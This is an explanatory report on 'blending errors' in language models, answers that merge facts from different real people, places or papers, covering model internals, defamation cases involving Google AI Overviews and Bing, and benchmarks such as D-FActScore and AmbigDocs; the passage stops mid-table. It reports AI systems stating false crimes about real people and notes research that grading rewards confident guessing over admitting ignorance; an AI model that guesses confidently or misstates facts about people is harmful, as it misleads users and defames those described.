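# Blending errors in language models

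## What a blending error is, and how language models store and read facts

A blending error is a wrong answer whose parts each belong to some real thing, but no single real thing has them all. For example, a citation may pair one paper's authors with another paper's title, or a biography may combine details about two people who share a name. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, make many kinds of factual error. Blending errors are easy to miss because a reader who checks any one part finds that it is true of something.

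The definition can be used as a test. For each part of the answer, a checker looks for real items that have it, such as a person, a paper, a software package or a place. These are the source items. The checker then looks for one item that has every part, which is the joint check. If every part has a source but no item passes the joint check, the answer is a blend.

Chiang and Lee (2024) give a real case in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. They gave Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, passages from Wikipedia and asked it for a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football player. The model wrote that Hanley was born in 1936, which is true of the swimmer, and died in 1970, which is true of the football player. Wikipedia supports every claim in the paragraph, so a checker that assesses each claim separately rates it fully correct, even though no such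 man existed. The paragraph would have contained no error if the model had described the two men separately and made clear that they were different people.

### An invented example

Suppose there were two fictional women named Anna Berg. One was a chemist, born in Oslo in 1901, and the other was a painter, born in Lund in 1930. A model's training text contains nobody else who resembles them. A user asks the model where and when the chemist Anna Berg was born.

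| Answer | Kind | Where the parts come from |
|---|---|---|
| "In Oslo, in 1901." | Correct | Both from the chemist |
| "In Oslo. I don't know the year." | Omission | Place from the chemist, no year |
| "In Turku, in 1917." | Pure invention | Neither woman |
| "In Lund, in 1930." | Whole-item swap | Both from the painter |
| "In Oslo, in 1930." | Blend | Place from the chemist, year from the painter |

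To distinguish swaps from blends, this report counts only the facts that the model adds. Written out in full, the swap is "the chemist Anna Berg was born in Lund in 1930", which joins one woman's profession to the other's birth and would pass for a blend. But the user supplied the profession, so it does not count. The distinction matters because the two errors may have different causes. A model that picks the wrong woman and then recalls her accurately will produce a swap, but the blend "In Oslo, in 1930" needs some further explanation.

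A model can also omit the whole answer by saying "I don't know". This deprives the user of a detail but states nothing false, and the model could have done it instead of giving any of the wrong answers above. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of grading models discourages it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. That would explain why a model answers at all, but not why its wrong answer contains the painter's year in particular.

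### Cases where the test is hard to apply

When only one field is wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the model borrowed it. If the chemist's place is right but her year comes out as 1930, the model may have taken the year from the painter or produced it by chance. How much the match proves depends on how many neighbours an investigator is willing to search. A neighbour is any item that resembles the first in name, type or topic, or that lies close to it in the model's internal representation. If the model picks at random among a hundred equally likely years, it has a 1 percent chance of matching the painter's. With fifty neighbours whose years are spread at random over the same century, the chance of matching at least one is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 40 percent. A match is therefore decent evidence of borrowing if the investigator named the neighbour in advance, but very little evidence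 if it turned up after a wide search.

While checking the reference lists of 50 survey papers on language models for *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) found a single wrong field in one list, which credited a 2023 *Nature* feature by Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden to "Jo, A." İlter noticed that the name matches the credit of the feature's illustrator, Pawel Jońca, and judged that the error probably came from automatically harvested metadata. If so, a language model may not have been involved, even though the author looks invented or perhaps borrowed.

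A part can also be so common that it could have come from anywhere. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. Millions of people were born on each of those dates, so each answer "traces to a real item", but only trivially. The three different dates suggest guessing, though a model that drew on a different neighbour each time would also give different dates. Common names raise the same problem. One false citation in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) is to a non-existent article on avatars in virtual environments by "John Smith and Jane Doe". Real people have those names, but nobody would call them the source of the citation. The test is useful only when a part is distinctive enough to point to a few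 candidates. If the decisive parts point to none, the error is better labelled pure invention.

### What the output leaves open

The definition describes only the answer, and the same answer can have different causes. "In Oslo, in 1930" might repeat a web page whose author had already confused the two women. The model might never have learned the chemist's year and made up a plausible one. The user might have pasted articles about both women into the prompt, and the model might have mixed up their years. Or the model might have recalled the painter's year from training instead of the chemist's. The model itself mixed facts only in the last two cases, which are examples of interference, the effect of one stored or stated fact on the recall of another.

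İlter makes the same point about citations. References that combine real elements into a nonexistent paper are consistent with generation by a language model, but an author working from memory or a reference manager with bad data could also produce some of them. In one of the surveys, the same invented co-authors recur across several entries, which makes independent human errors a less likely explanation, but İlter does not treat the cause as established. For stronger evidence, researchers have to compare matches against chance, train models on data whose contents they control, or examine the model's internals.

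### Related terms

The general word for false output is "hallucination", which has no agreed meaning. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, defines it broadly as plausible but non-factual content, which covers blends, swaps and inventions. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. They propose restricting the word to confident errors and counting expressions of uncertainty separately, which would exclude omissions.

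"Confabulation" comes from medicine, where it means the false accounts that some patients with brain damage give, without meaning to deceive, in place of missing memories. Some researchers prefer it to "hallucination" for everything models get wrong. Kim and colleagues use it more narrowly. They put the same question to a model in many wordings and settings, without adding hints. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original mistake a "semantic illusion"; if none does and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. A blend can be either. If a reworded question produces 1901 for the chemist, the model was able to give the right year all along, which somewhat strengthens the case for interference. The test doesn't show where 1930 came from, however.

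Conflation is an older term from data management. *An Error Taxonomy for Property Graph Data* (2026) uses it for a single record that holds information about more than one real entity. Its example is a database entry that merges two songs named "Hello", one by Adele and one by Lionel Richie, and has lost the release year of the first and the track count of the second. Programs that work out which mentions in a text refer to the same character make a comparable mistake. The error analysis in *Mahānāma* (2025) separates these "conflated" entities from missing and extra ones, which is similar to separating blends from omissions and inventions. The term is hard to apply to language models because it describes how information is stored, and a model may store two people separately but still mix them in an answer.

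Two newer terms come closer to describing a blending error. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave the name "amalgamated hallucination" to false statements that mix true ones, an effect they produced in training experiments. Cossio applies the phrase more loosely, to answers that wrongly combine several facts or conditions from one prompt. İlter's "chimeric reference" is a citation to a nonexistent publication whose elements are each plausible and partly drawn from real ones. Because the elements need only be partly real, the term covers a real paper's subject listed under invented authors, whereas a strict blend needs a real source for every part. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) uses "chimera" even more loosely. Its "distant chimera" is any unverified citation whose similarity to the best match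 in a database is between 30 and 49 out of 100, with no second source required.

### Inside a language model

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the revision as a sum. Leaving out some rescaling, the hidden state *h* after layer ℓ is

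$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feedforward}_\ell$$

so whatever earlier layers wrote stays in the running total unless a later layer cancels it.

Attention is the component that moves information between tokens. In models of this type, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The hidden states over the name can therefore carry the profession in "the chemist Anna Berg" but not in "Anna Berg, the chemist", where the model has to tell the two women apart at a later token.

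The feed-forward component, also known as an MLP, works on each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by one large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A common reading treats the rows of the first matrix as keys, which are patterns that the hidden state may match, and the columns of the second as values, which are the information that a match adds to the total. On this reading, a feed-forward layer is an associative memory, and much work since 2021 locates stored facts there. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) cautions that knowing where facts reside does not explain how a question reaches them. Still, on this reading, two subjects with similar hidden states will match many of the same keys, which could cause errors. Models also represent more features in a hidden state than it has numbers, which is called superposition.

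The usual measure of resemblance between two hidden states is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Key overlap is the cosine similarity between a model's representations of two subjects.

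A language model stores some facts in its trained weights and reads others from the prompt, which it has only for the length of the conversation. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested what happens when the two conflict, using prompts that made false claims, such as that the grass is purple. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B went along with such claims 90 percent of the time when the prompt stated them with authority ("definitely"), but 14 percent of the time when it presented them as unverified rumour. Blends can draw on both sources. Both Dick Hanleys were in the prompt, whereas a model asked about Anna Berg with no documents attached can use only its weights.

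Researchers find out what a hidden state contains by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from the hidden state, such as whether the Anna Berg in question is the chemist. High accuracy shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), where models had to infer a task from examples in the prompt, a probe identified the task with 100 percent accuracy, but transplanting the hidden state at a single position did not transfer the task in any trial.

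Such transplants are interventions, in which a researcher changes a hidden state while the model runs and watches the output. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate the most common type, activation patching, with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the hidden state at one layer and one token with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that hidden state contained enough information to change it, whereas if the answer is still "Rome", the information that mattered was somewhere else.

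Another method adds a chosen direction to the hidden state. Shih and colleagues computed the average difference between hidden states for authoritative and for doubtful claims. Adding four times that difference to the hidden state in the rumour prompts raised Qwen's acceptance of the false claim from 14 to 76 percent. Researchers can also delete a direction to test whether the model depends on it. If deletion has no effect, the result is hard to interpret, because the information may still be present in another form. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows that after the one direction a probe found is deleted, a newly trained probe can still detect the information in the hidden state.

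## Reported cases involving people and places

Chiang and Lee produced their composite Dick Hanley in an experiment, but commercial search tools have made similar errors about living people. The best-documented examples come from lawsuits and from newspapers that followed up a complaint. Most involve AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. To produce one, Google searches the web and puts text from the pages it finds into a language model's prompt, a step called retrieval. The model then writes a summary with links.

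### People who share a name

The simplest case involves Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In *Large Libel Models*, a Technology Policy Institute podcast episode, the law professor Eugene Volokh describes a lawsuit over Bing's answer to a search for Jeffery Battle, an aerospace expert and adjunct professor. The answer began with his career, then continued "Battle, however," and reported a conviction for what Volokh calls "essentially a terrorism offense". The convicted man was someone else, Jeffrey Battle, whose first name ends in "-rey" instead of "-ery". The answer is a blend because neither man fits all of it. Volokh adds that an ordinary list of search results might have shown a story about each man, and the user might have realised that they were two people.

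In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, cancelled a performance by Ashley MacIsaac, a well-known fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia. Its leaders had read in a Google AI Overview that he had convictions for sexual assault and internet luring, and MacIsaac learned of these claims from them. He had been due to play on 19 December. According to National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026), he said in a later court filing that Google's summaries also put him on a sex offender registry for 20 years. All of this was false. The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) mentions only one public record of legal trouble, a discharge for cannabis possession more than two decades earlier.

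The convictions appear to belong to a real man who shares only the musician's surname. The Globe and Mail reports that the summary blended the musician's biography with that of another MacIsaac, who "appears to be" a resident of Newfoundland and Labrador. In The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025), the musician says the content came from online articles about a man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. Neither report reproduces those articles, so readers cannot check each offence against the other man's record. Most of the offences may be his, but the model could have added one or got a detail wrong.

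The best evidence of mixing is a search described by The Globe and Mail. A few days after the cancellation, searching for the musician's name alone no longer produced an AI-written biography, but adding a town connected to the other man still produced a summary with the words "convicted of sexual assault". Adding the town probably changed which pages the system retrieved, which suggests that pages about the other man supplied the conviction. But MacIsaac had already posted about the error on social media, so by then there were also pages that mentioned him and the offences together. Google's spokesperson would say only that its features sometimes "misinterpret web content or miss some context", which is compatible with a mix-up but describes Overviews in general.

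The First Nation apologised and blamed "mistaken identity caused by an AI error". MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million, arguing among other things that the Overview had a defective design. He had told The Canadian Press in December that Google had apologised, but in his claim he says it never offered to. National Post found that by May, a search for the other man's offences returned a warning that Google had wrongly linked them to the musician. MacIsaac discontinued the suit on 29 July 2026. Ridder (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* that the notice gives no reason and that no court tested the claims.

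### People who share a story

James "Jimmy" Keene and Larry Hall have quite different names, but anyone who writes about Keene is likely to mention Hall. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in the 1990s and was sentenced to ten years. The FBI offered to free him if he befriended Hall, a suspected serial killer, in prison and gathered evidence against him. Keene did so, and the authorities expunged his conviction. Hall is still in prison. Keene's memoir became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

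Keene is suing Google in federal court in Illinois. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the first ruling in the case, which lists four statements that Keene says appeared in AI Overviews between 24 May and 27 June 2025. Hall's record explains some but not all of their content.

| Alleged statement about Keene | True of Keene? | True of Hall? |
|---|---|---|
| "serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions" | No | The life sentence is; it followed a conviction for one kidnapping |
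| "serving a life sentence without parole for the murders of three women" | No | The life sentence is; no court has convicted him of murder |
| "was convicted of drug trafficking" | Close: he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to distribute drugs, and the conviction was later expunged | No |
| "serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina" | No | Yes |

Butner is the most useful detail for tracing the error because it is far more distinctive than a life sentence. An investigator would first check Hall, who is serving a life sentence there.

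The wording also suggests a mix-up with Hall. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a report on a small legal news site, describes the amended complaint Keene filed on 14 October 2026 and quotes an Overview from 15 June 2026 as saying "He is serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina." At least one online biography of Keene contains exactly that sentence, but there "He" means Hall. A system that copied the sentence and took "He" to mean Keene would turn a true statement into a false one. That would also explain how, as Keene alleges, the Overviews could cite a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false claims. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has established it.

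Taken alone, the Butner statement is a whole-item swap, since every fact the system added belongs to Hall. An Overview that also mentioned Keene's memoir would be a blend, but the ruling quotes only fragments. The claim about three murders fits neither label well, because it combines Hall's real sentence with convictions he does not have. The model may have garbled the suspicions against Hall or made up the number. Some of the newer statements in the amended complaint don't trace back to Hall. Keene says that Overviews in July and September 2026 called him a "drug/gun dealer" and attributed a weapons conspiracy to him, although he never sold guns or faced a weapons charge.

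The searches were harmless. Keene says that the first three statements came up for "Jimmy Keene net worth" and the fourth for "Is Jimmy Keene still alive". There is often no reliable figure for a private person's net worth, and the system could have left it out. According to the amended complaint, one Overview did omit the figure, but the stated reason was that the name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth", a damaging description that nobody had asked for. Google can also show no summary at all, as it did for MacIsaac's name after he complained.

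On 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin allowed the case to proceed on all the statements except the one about drug trafficking. At this stage a judge has to accept the facts as the plaintiff tells them, so the ruling does not establish that Keene's account is true. It also does not settle where the false statements came from. Durkin did address whether readers can be expected to catch the errors, a question that matters for any blend. Google argued that users could easily check the linked Wikipedia article. Durkin answered that someone who looks up a person's net worth on Google wants facts and, without a reason to doubt the summary, will often not read further.

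Keene says he complained three times in 2025 and received an apology each time. If the Butner sentence did reappear in June 2026, a random guess is a poor explanation for it. However, the same web page could have caused the error both times, which makes the repetition weaker evidence.

### Companies in the same trade

In June 2026, the Munich regional court issued a temporary injunction barring Google from spreading false claims about two local publishers in its Overviews. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) explains that when users searched for the companies together with "scam", a word Google's autocomplete suggested, the summaries tied the publishers to scams and subscription traps. Moody (2026), in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, quotes a summary of the ruling by the news site The Decoder. According to the court, the system had confused the publishers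 with other companies that really were dubious, and had drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources.

This is better evidence than a plaintiff's allegation, but press accounts do not identify the other companies, so outsiders can't trace each complaint to the firm it concerned. Complaints about subscriptions are common enough to fit many firms. Both mixing and the search term could easily have contributed to the error. Someone who types a company's name and "scam" is already suggesting the answer, and Shih and colleagues' experiments show how readily a small model can accept a false claim in its prompt. The ruling is also preliminary. According to Security Management, Google told reporters that it would appeal and described the decision as "not yet final".

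Blends create an unusual legal problem, because every page behind a false summary may be accurate. Someone defamed in an article that a search engine links to can at least pursue its writer, but when the engine combines two truthful articles into one false statement, there is no such writer to pursue. The Munich court treated the Overview as Google's own content for a similar reason, which was that the system had written something new. Howard Winkler, a Canadian defamation lawyer not involved in MacIsaac's case, made a similar argument to National Post. Canada's Supreme Court decided in 2011 that merely linking to a defamatory page is not publishing it, but Winkler found it hard to imagine that Google could avoid being the publisher of a summary its own system wrote.

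### Places

When a language model blends two places, people can end up planning trips to somewhere that does not exist. In September 2025 the BBC reported on tourists in Peru who planned to hike to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which they had found with an AI tool. A local guide told them there was no such canyon and said its name combined the names of two real places.

The guide's explanation is believable, but only half of it is easy to check. Humantay is the name of a mountain and a lake in the Cusco region, and the name is distinctive enough to count as a source. "Sacred" could come from the Sacred Valley, a famous destination in the same region, but travel writers call many Andean sites sacred, and "canyon" is an ordinary word. A model could have produced the same result by attaching a stock tourist phrase to one real name. The case is good evidence that the model built a false destination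 around a real name, but weaker evidence that it mixed two particular places.

There seems to be little systematic evidence on how often models merge one place with another, apart from a training experiment with city names that is covered later with the other training studies. This is surprising, because places should be easier to test than people. Many towns share a name, and public gazetteers list the coordinates, region and population of each. A researcher could ask a model for all three facts about one Springfield, then check whether any wrong answers match another Springfield. If all three answers match the same wrong town, the model has probably swapped the two, whereas a mix of facts from different Springfields suggests a blend. To rule out coincidence, the researcher would also need to measure how often wrong answers match towns with unrelated names.

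### How often, and from where

The cases show that blends and swaps reach the public and do damage, but nobody can calculate an error rate from them. That would require checking a random sample of summaries, whereas newspapers and courts hear only about errors that hurt someone who then finds out. MacIsaac learned of his because a host confronted him, and he told The Globe and Mail that he may have lost earlier work for the same reason without knowing it. If the system had given MacIsaac the other man's birthplace instead of the man's convictions, probably no newspaper would have reported it. The number of cases against Google also doesn't show that its system is worse than others, since many more people use its search engine. Researchers can measure error rates by testing models on people who share a name, as the next section describes.

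The reports also do not establish what caused the mixing. In MacIsaac's case, the system may have retrieved pages about both men and merged them. It may have retrieved only pages about the other man and treated them as pages about the fiddler. Or it may have retrieved only pages about the fiddler, and the model added the convictions from its stored facts. The links beneath an Overview do not show which of these happened, because a model can cite one page while using information from elsewhere.

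An engineer with the original records could test whether the error depended on the pages in the model's prompt or could come from its stored facts alone. If the convictions disappeared from the same model's summary once the other man's pages were removed from the prompt, those pages were needed for the error. If the convictions still appeared when no page in the prompt included them, the stored facts were enough. This test would require the exact pages and model version behind the original summary, which outsiders do not normally have. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over such records. MacIsaac's lawsuit ended before any court tested his claims. Keene's is still going, and as of mid-October 2026 Google had not yet responded to the amended complaint.

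## Tests on people and things that share a name

Researchers can measure how often a model mixes people up by giving it pages about several people with the same name, asking for a biography and checking whose facts it includes. Chiang and Lee began this line of research in 2024. They took 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name. On average, 4.6 people shared each name. For each name, a search program picked five Wikipedia passages of about 100 words, and the model had to write a biography from those passages alone. The passages kept their titles, some with labels such as "Dick Hanley (swimmer)", so a careful writer could often have told the people apart.

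Chiang and Lee sorted the biographies by how many real people the facts came from and by how many people a reader with no other knowledge would think the text described.

| Type | Real people | People a reader would see | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 1 | John Stewart, a Northern Irish politician |
| Merged | 2 or more | 1 | John Hemming, a historian and explorer, with facts from two other John Hemmings |
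| Kept apart | 2 or more | 2 or more | Joseph F. Smith, a church president, and Joseph F. Smith, a US congressman |

The Hemming paragraph began with the explorer's birth and childhood, then gave him a second man's grammar school and a third man's physics degree.

### How a merged biography passes a fact-check

FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, was the standard measure of accuracy in long answers. A language model first splits the text into short claims, each containing one piece of information. A person or another model then checks each claim against a reference source, in this case Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that the source supports.

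The merged Dick Hanley paragraph passed because it was split into separate claims, and "Dick Hanley died in 1970" does not show on its own that the paragraph was about the swimmer. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists, among the measure's assumptions, that pieces of information in the reference source do not conflict or overlap. Wikipedia breaks that assumption whenever two people share a name and the checker identifies them by name alone.

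Chiang and Lee's replacement, D-FActScore, adds two steps between the splitting and the checking:

1. Split the text into claims, as before.
2. Group the claims that a reader would take to describe the same person.
3. Link each group to one real person, choosing the one whose Wikipedia page supports the most claims in the group.
4. Check every claim in the group against that person's page only.

If *A* is the full set of claims, *A<sub>i</sub>* is one group and *C<sub>i</sub>* is the page linked to it, then

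$$\text{D-FActScore} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_i \sum_{a \in A_i} \mathbb{1}[\,C_i \text{ supports } a\,]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the page supports the claim and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a user asks a model for a biography of "Anna Berg", and the model receives pages about two fictional people with that name, a chemist (Oslo, 1901) and a painter (Lund, 1930).

| Biography | FActScore | D-FActScore |
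|---|---|---|
| "Anna Berg was a chemist, born in Oslo in 1901." | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| "Anna Berg was a chemist, born in Oslo in 1930." | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| "Anna Berg was a chemist, born in Oslo in 1917." | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| "One Anna Berg was a chemist, born in Oslo in 1901. Another was a painter, born in Lund in 1930." | 6/6 | 6/6 |

In the second row, the chemist's page supports two claims and the painter's supports one, so D-FActScore links the group to the chemist and counts the year as unsupported. The third row has the same D-FActScore, although its year is invented. The gap between the two scores identifies mixing, since it appears only when the wrong fact is true of another Anna Berg.

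D-FActScore does not catch a whole-item swap. If the user had asked about the chemist and the model had answered "In Lund, in 1930", D-FActScore would link both claims to the painter and score the answer 2/2. This did not matter in Chiang and Lee's experiment, where the prompt gave only a name and the answer could be about anyone with that name.

Three hired annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models: ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and the open models Tulu and Llama-2.

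| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap | Real people per text | People a reader would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Tulu (13B) | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Llama-2 (13B) | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

Llama-2 scores higher than Tulu on the old measure but lower on the new one. Chiang and Lee found that Llama-2 copied sentences faithfully from the passages but was worse than Tulu at distinguishing the people in them. ChatGPT usually made clear that it was describing two people.

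These are averages, so they do not give the share of biographies that were merged. For Llama-2, the two counts of people differ by 0.7. If every merged text combined two people, about 70 percent of its biographies would be merged. The share would be lower if some combined three, as the Hemming text did. The gap in scores is smaller because the scores depend on how many facts are misplaced, and one borrowed detail among twenty correct ones barely lowers the score.

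Chiang and Lee then automated the scoring and ran all 500 names through five models, adding Vicuna and a larger Llama-2. The gap was 8.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 8.6 for the 13-billion version, so size alone hardly helped. The automatic scores probably understate the problem. On the biographies the annotators had also scored, the automatic method found a gap of only 8.9 points for the smaller Llama-2, while the annotators' scores gave 16.4.

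All five models are now old, but the weakness in the scoring remains. According to *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), most work on the accuracy of long answers still treats an answer as a flat list of independent checks. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a newer model keeps namesakes apart.

### Questions with several right answers

Biographies are slow to check because they can contain almost anything. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) instead uses short questions with one known answer for each person or thing that shares a name. For example, the answer to when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate is 1829 to 1838 for Felix Grundy and 1929 to 1930 for Joseph R. Grundy. The dataset has 36,098 questions, many about places, buildings or schools, and each comes with Wikipedia passages about the different people or things with that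 name.

Lee and colleagues sorted answers into five types. For Senator Grundy, GPT-4 gave a *complete* answer, with both men and their dates. Mistral-7B gave a *partial* answer, with only Felix Grundy and his dates. GPT-3.5 gave an *ambiguous* answer, with Felix's dates for "Senator Grundy" but without saying which one. Llama-2-7B gave a *merged* answer, in which one Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. The fifth type is *no answer*. The merged type is somewhat broader than a blend because it also includes answers that list several dates without attaching any to a person.

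When given passages about all the people or things that shared a name, GPT-4 gave a complete answer about 38 percent of the time and Mistral-7B about 33 percent. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards giving each answer with the name of the right person or thing, all five tested models scored between 0.70 and 0.80 when they had one passage at a time, but below 0.5 when they had the passages together. Much of the drop came from omitted answers. GPT-3.5, for example, often gave one correct answer and stopped.

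Two worked examples of complete answers in the prompt raised GPT-4 to 58 percent and Mistral-7B to 43 percent, and the larger models gave fewer merged answers. Those models could evidently keep people apart more often than they did by default, so inability is a poor explanation for at least some of the merging.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 1,000 of the same questions. A correct answer had to include every right answer and no wrong one. With all the passages in one prompt, Llama-3.3-70B succeeded on 54.2 percent, GPT-4o-mini on 51.5 percent and Qwen2.5-72B on 41.2 percent. When separate copies of the model each read one passage and compared answers over several rounds, and a final step combined the results, success rose to 58.2, 63.0 and 52.7 percent respectively. Reading the passages separately may have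 prevented some mixing, but it may also have stopped the model from overlooking a less prominent person. The scoring cannot separate these two effects, because it checks whether the answers are present, not which person the model attached them to.

A system that notices an ambiguity can also ask the user about it. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that search the web in several steps. Its 211 tasks, mostly in Chinese, contained 463 ambiguities, 38 percent of which were descriptions that fitted more than one entity. Without being told to watch for ambiguity, the best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, solved 43.1 percent of the tasks and asked 0.84 questions per task, although the tasks averaged 2.2 ambiguities. Telling models to watch for ambiguity raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 40.8 to 53.1 percent but left Claude Opus 4.7's at about 39 percent.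 The failures include wrong guesses and abandoned searches as well as any blends. Some developers have their tools ask before searching. For example, *mimeo* (2026), which compiles profiles of experts from web pages, first checks whether a name is ambiguous and, if it is, has the user choose a person.

### Shared names in stored facts

In the tests with passages, the model has to keep track of which fact belongs to whom, and a developer can help by sorting the pages or removing some. A model that answers from its trained weights has no pages to sort, so it has to recall the right person's facts from the name and the rest of the question. If it answers wrongly, it may never have learned those facts, it may have confused the person with someone else, or both.

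*To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) aims to separate these causes using 49 names that belong both to a company and to something else, such as Jaguar, Amazon and Disney. The researchers first confirmed that six models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, could describe both meanings when the prompt specified which one. Then they asked for a property that fits only one meaning, such as Boeing's date of birth. The models used the right meaning 80 percent of the time, or 90.5 percent if the prompt also stated the type, as in "person Boeing".

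Sedova and colleagues also identified each model's preferred meaning for a name by asking it to sort names into groups. When the question did not state the type, the models were right 85.4 percent of the time if it required the preferred meaning and 74.5 percent if it required the other. One common error was to give a company's founding date as a person's date of birth, which is closer to swapping one item for another than to blending the two. The graders checked only which meaning a model had chosen, so they would not have counted a blend inside an answer.

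The models were also inconsistent about facts they had just given. GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on 5 December 1901, then gave that date as correct. A model's rejection of its own earlier answer is therefore poor evidence that the answer was mixed up.

The clearest comparison between facts recalled from memory and facts given in the prompt uses people with similar careers instead of shared names. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. The model had to choose between the two names. Working from memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose wrongly 23.9 percent of the time at a low reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 11.8 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2.5 percent. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning was wrong 37.2 percent of the time. When the prompt included profiles of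 both scientists, DeepSeek's error rate fell to 3.4 percent, Claude's to 0.2 percent and the other two to zero. Gemini had helped write the questions, which may have favoured it.

The profiles could have helped just by supplying facts the models lacked, so the researchers also asked about the deciding fact for each scientist in separate questions. Claude at the low setting answered both questions correctly for 76 percent of the descriptions, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19 percent of those cases. With more reasoning, this error rate fell to 2.6 percent. So a model can have the relevant facts and fail to use them when choosing between two similar people. The test doesn't show whether it would also mix their details in a biography, because a model choosing between two names can't blend or omit details.

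Popularity only partly explains how models handle shared names. Sedova and colleagues found that models tended to choose a name's more popular meaning. But in the test on scientists, every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. And when the models Chiang and Lee tested wrote about only one of several available namesakes, they chose the one with the most Wikipedia views only about half the time.

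There seems to be no published count of how often current models blend namesakes from stored facts alone, even in larger tests of what models remember about people. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about 4,685 people, projects and other items. A biography of the wrong namesake scores zero, the same as "unknown", while a blend could pass if it contained one specific fact about the right person.

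### False merges in extracted knowledge bases

Another way to study names in a model's memory is to write that memory out as a database. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) did this with GPT-5.1 in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*. They asked the model for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about the people, places and things in its answers, and so on until they had 38.4 million facts about 1.6 million entities.

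Each time a name came up, a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, decided whether it referred to an existing entry. It compared the fact containing the name with short descriptions of the five entries whose names were most similar. If none matched, GPT-5.1 wrote a description of the new item, and GPT-5-mini compared that description with entries that had exactly the same name. This process gave Munich the city and *Munich* the film separate entries.

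The system could put two different things in one entry (a false merge) or give one thing two entries (a false split). The researchers checked 100 decisions of each kind by hand.

| Decision | Errors in 100 |
|---|---|
| Merged a name into an entry with the same name | 2 false merges |
| Merged a name into an entry with a different name | 9 false merges |
| Kept two entries with the same name apart | 0 false splits |
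| Kept entries with different names apart | 5 false splits |

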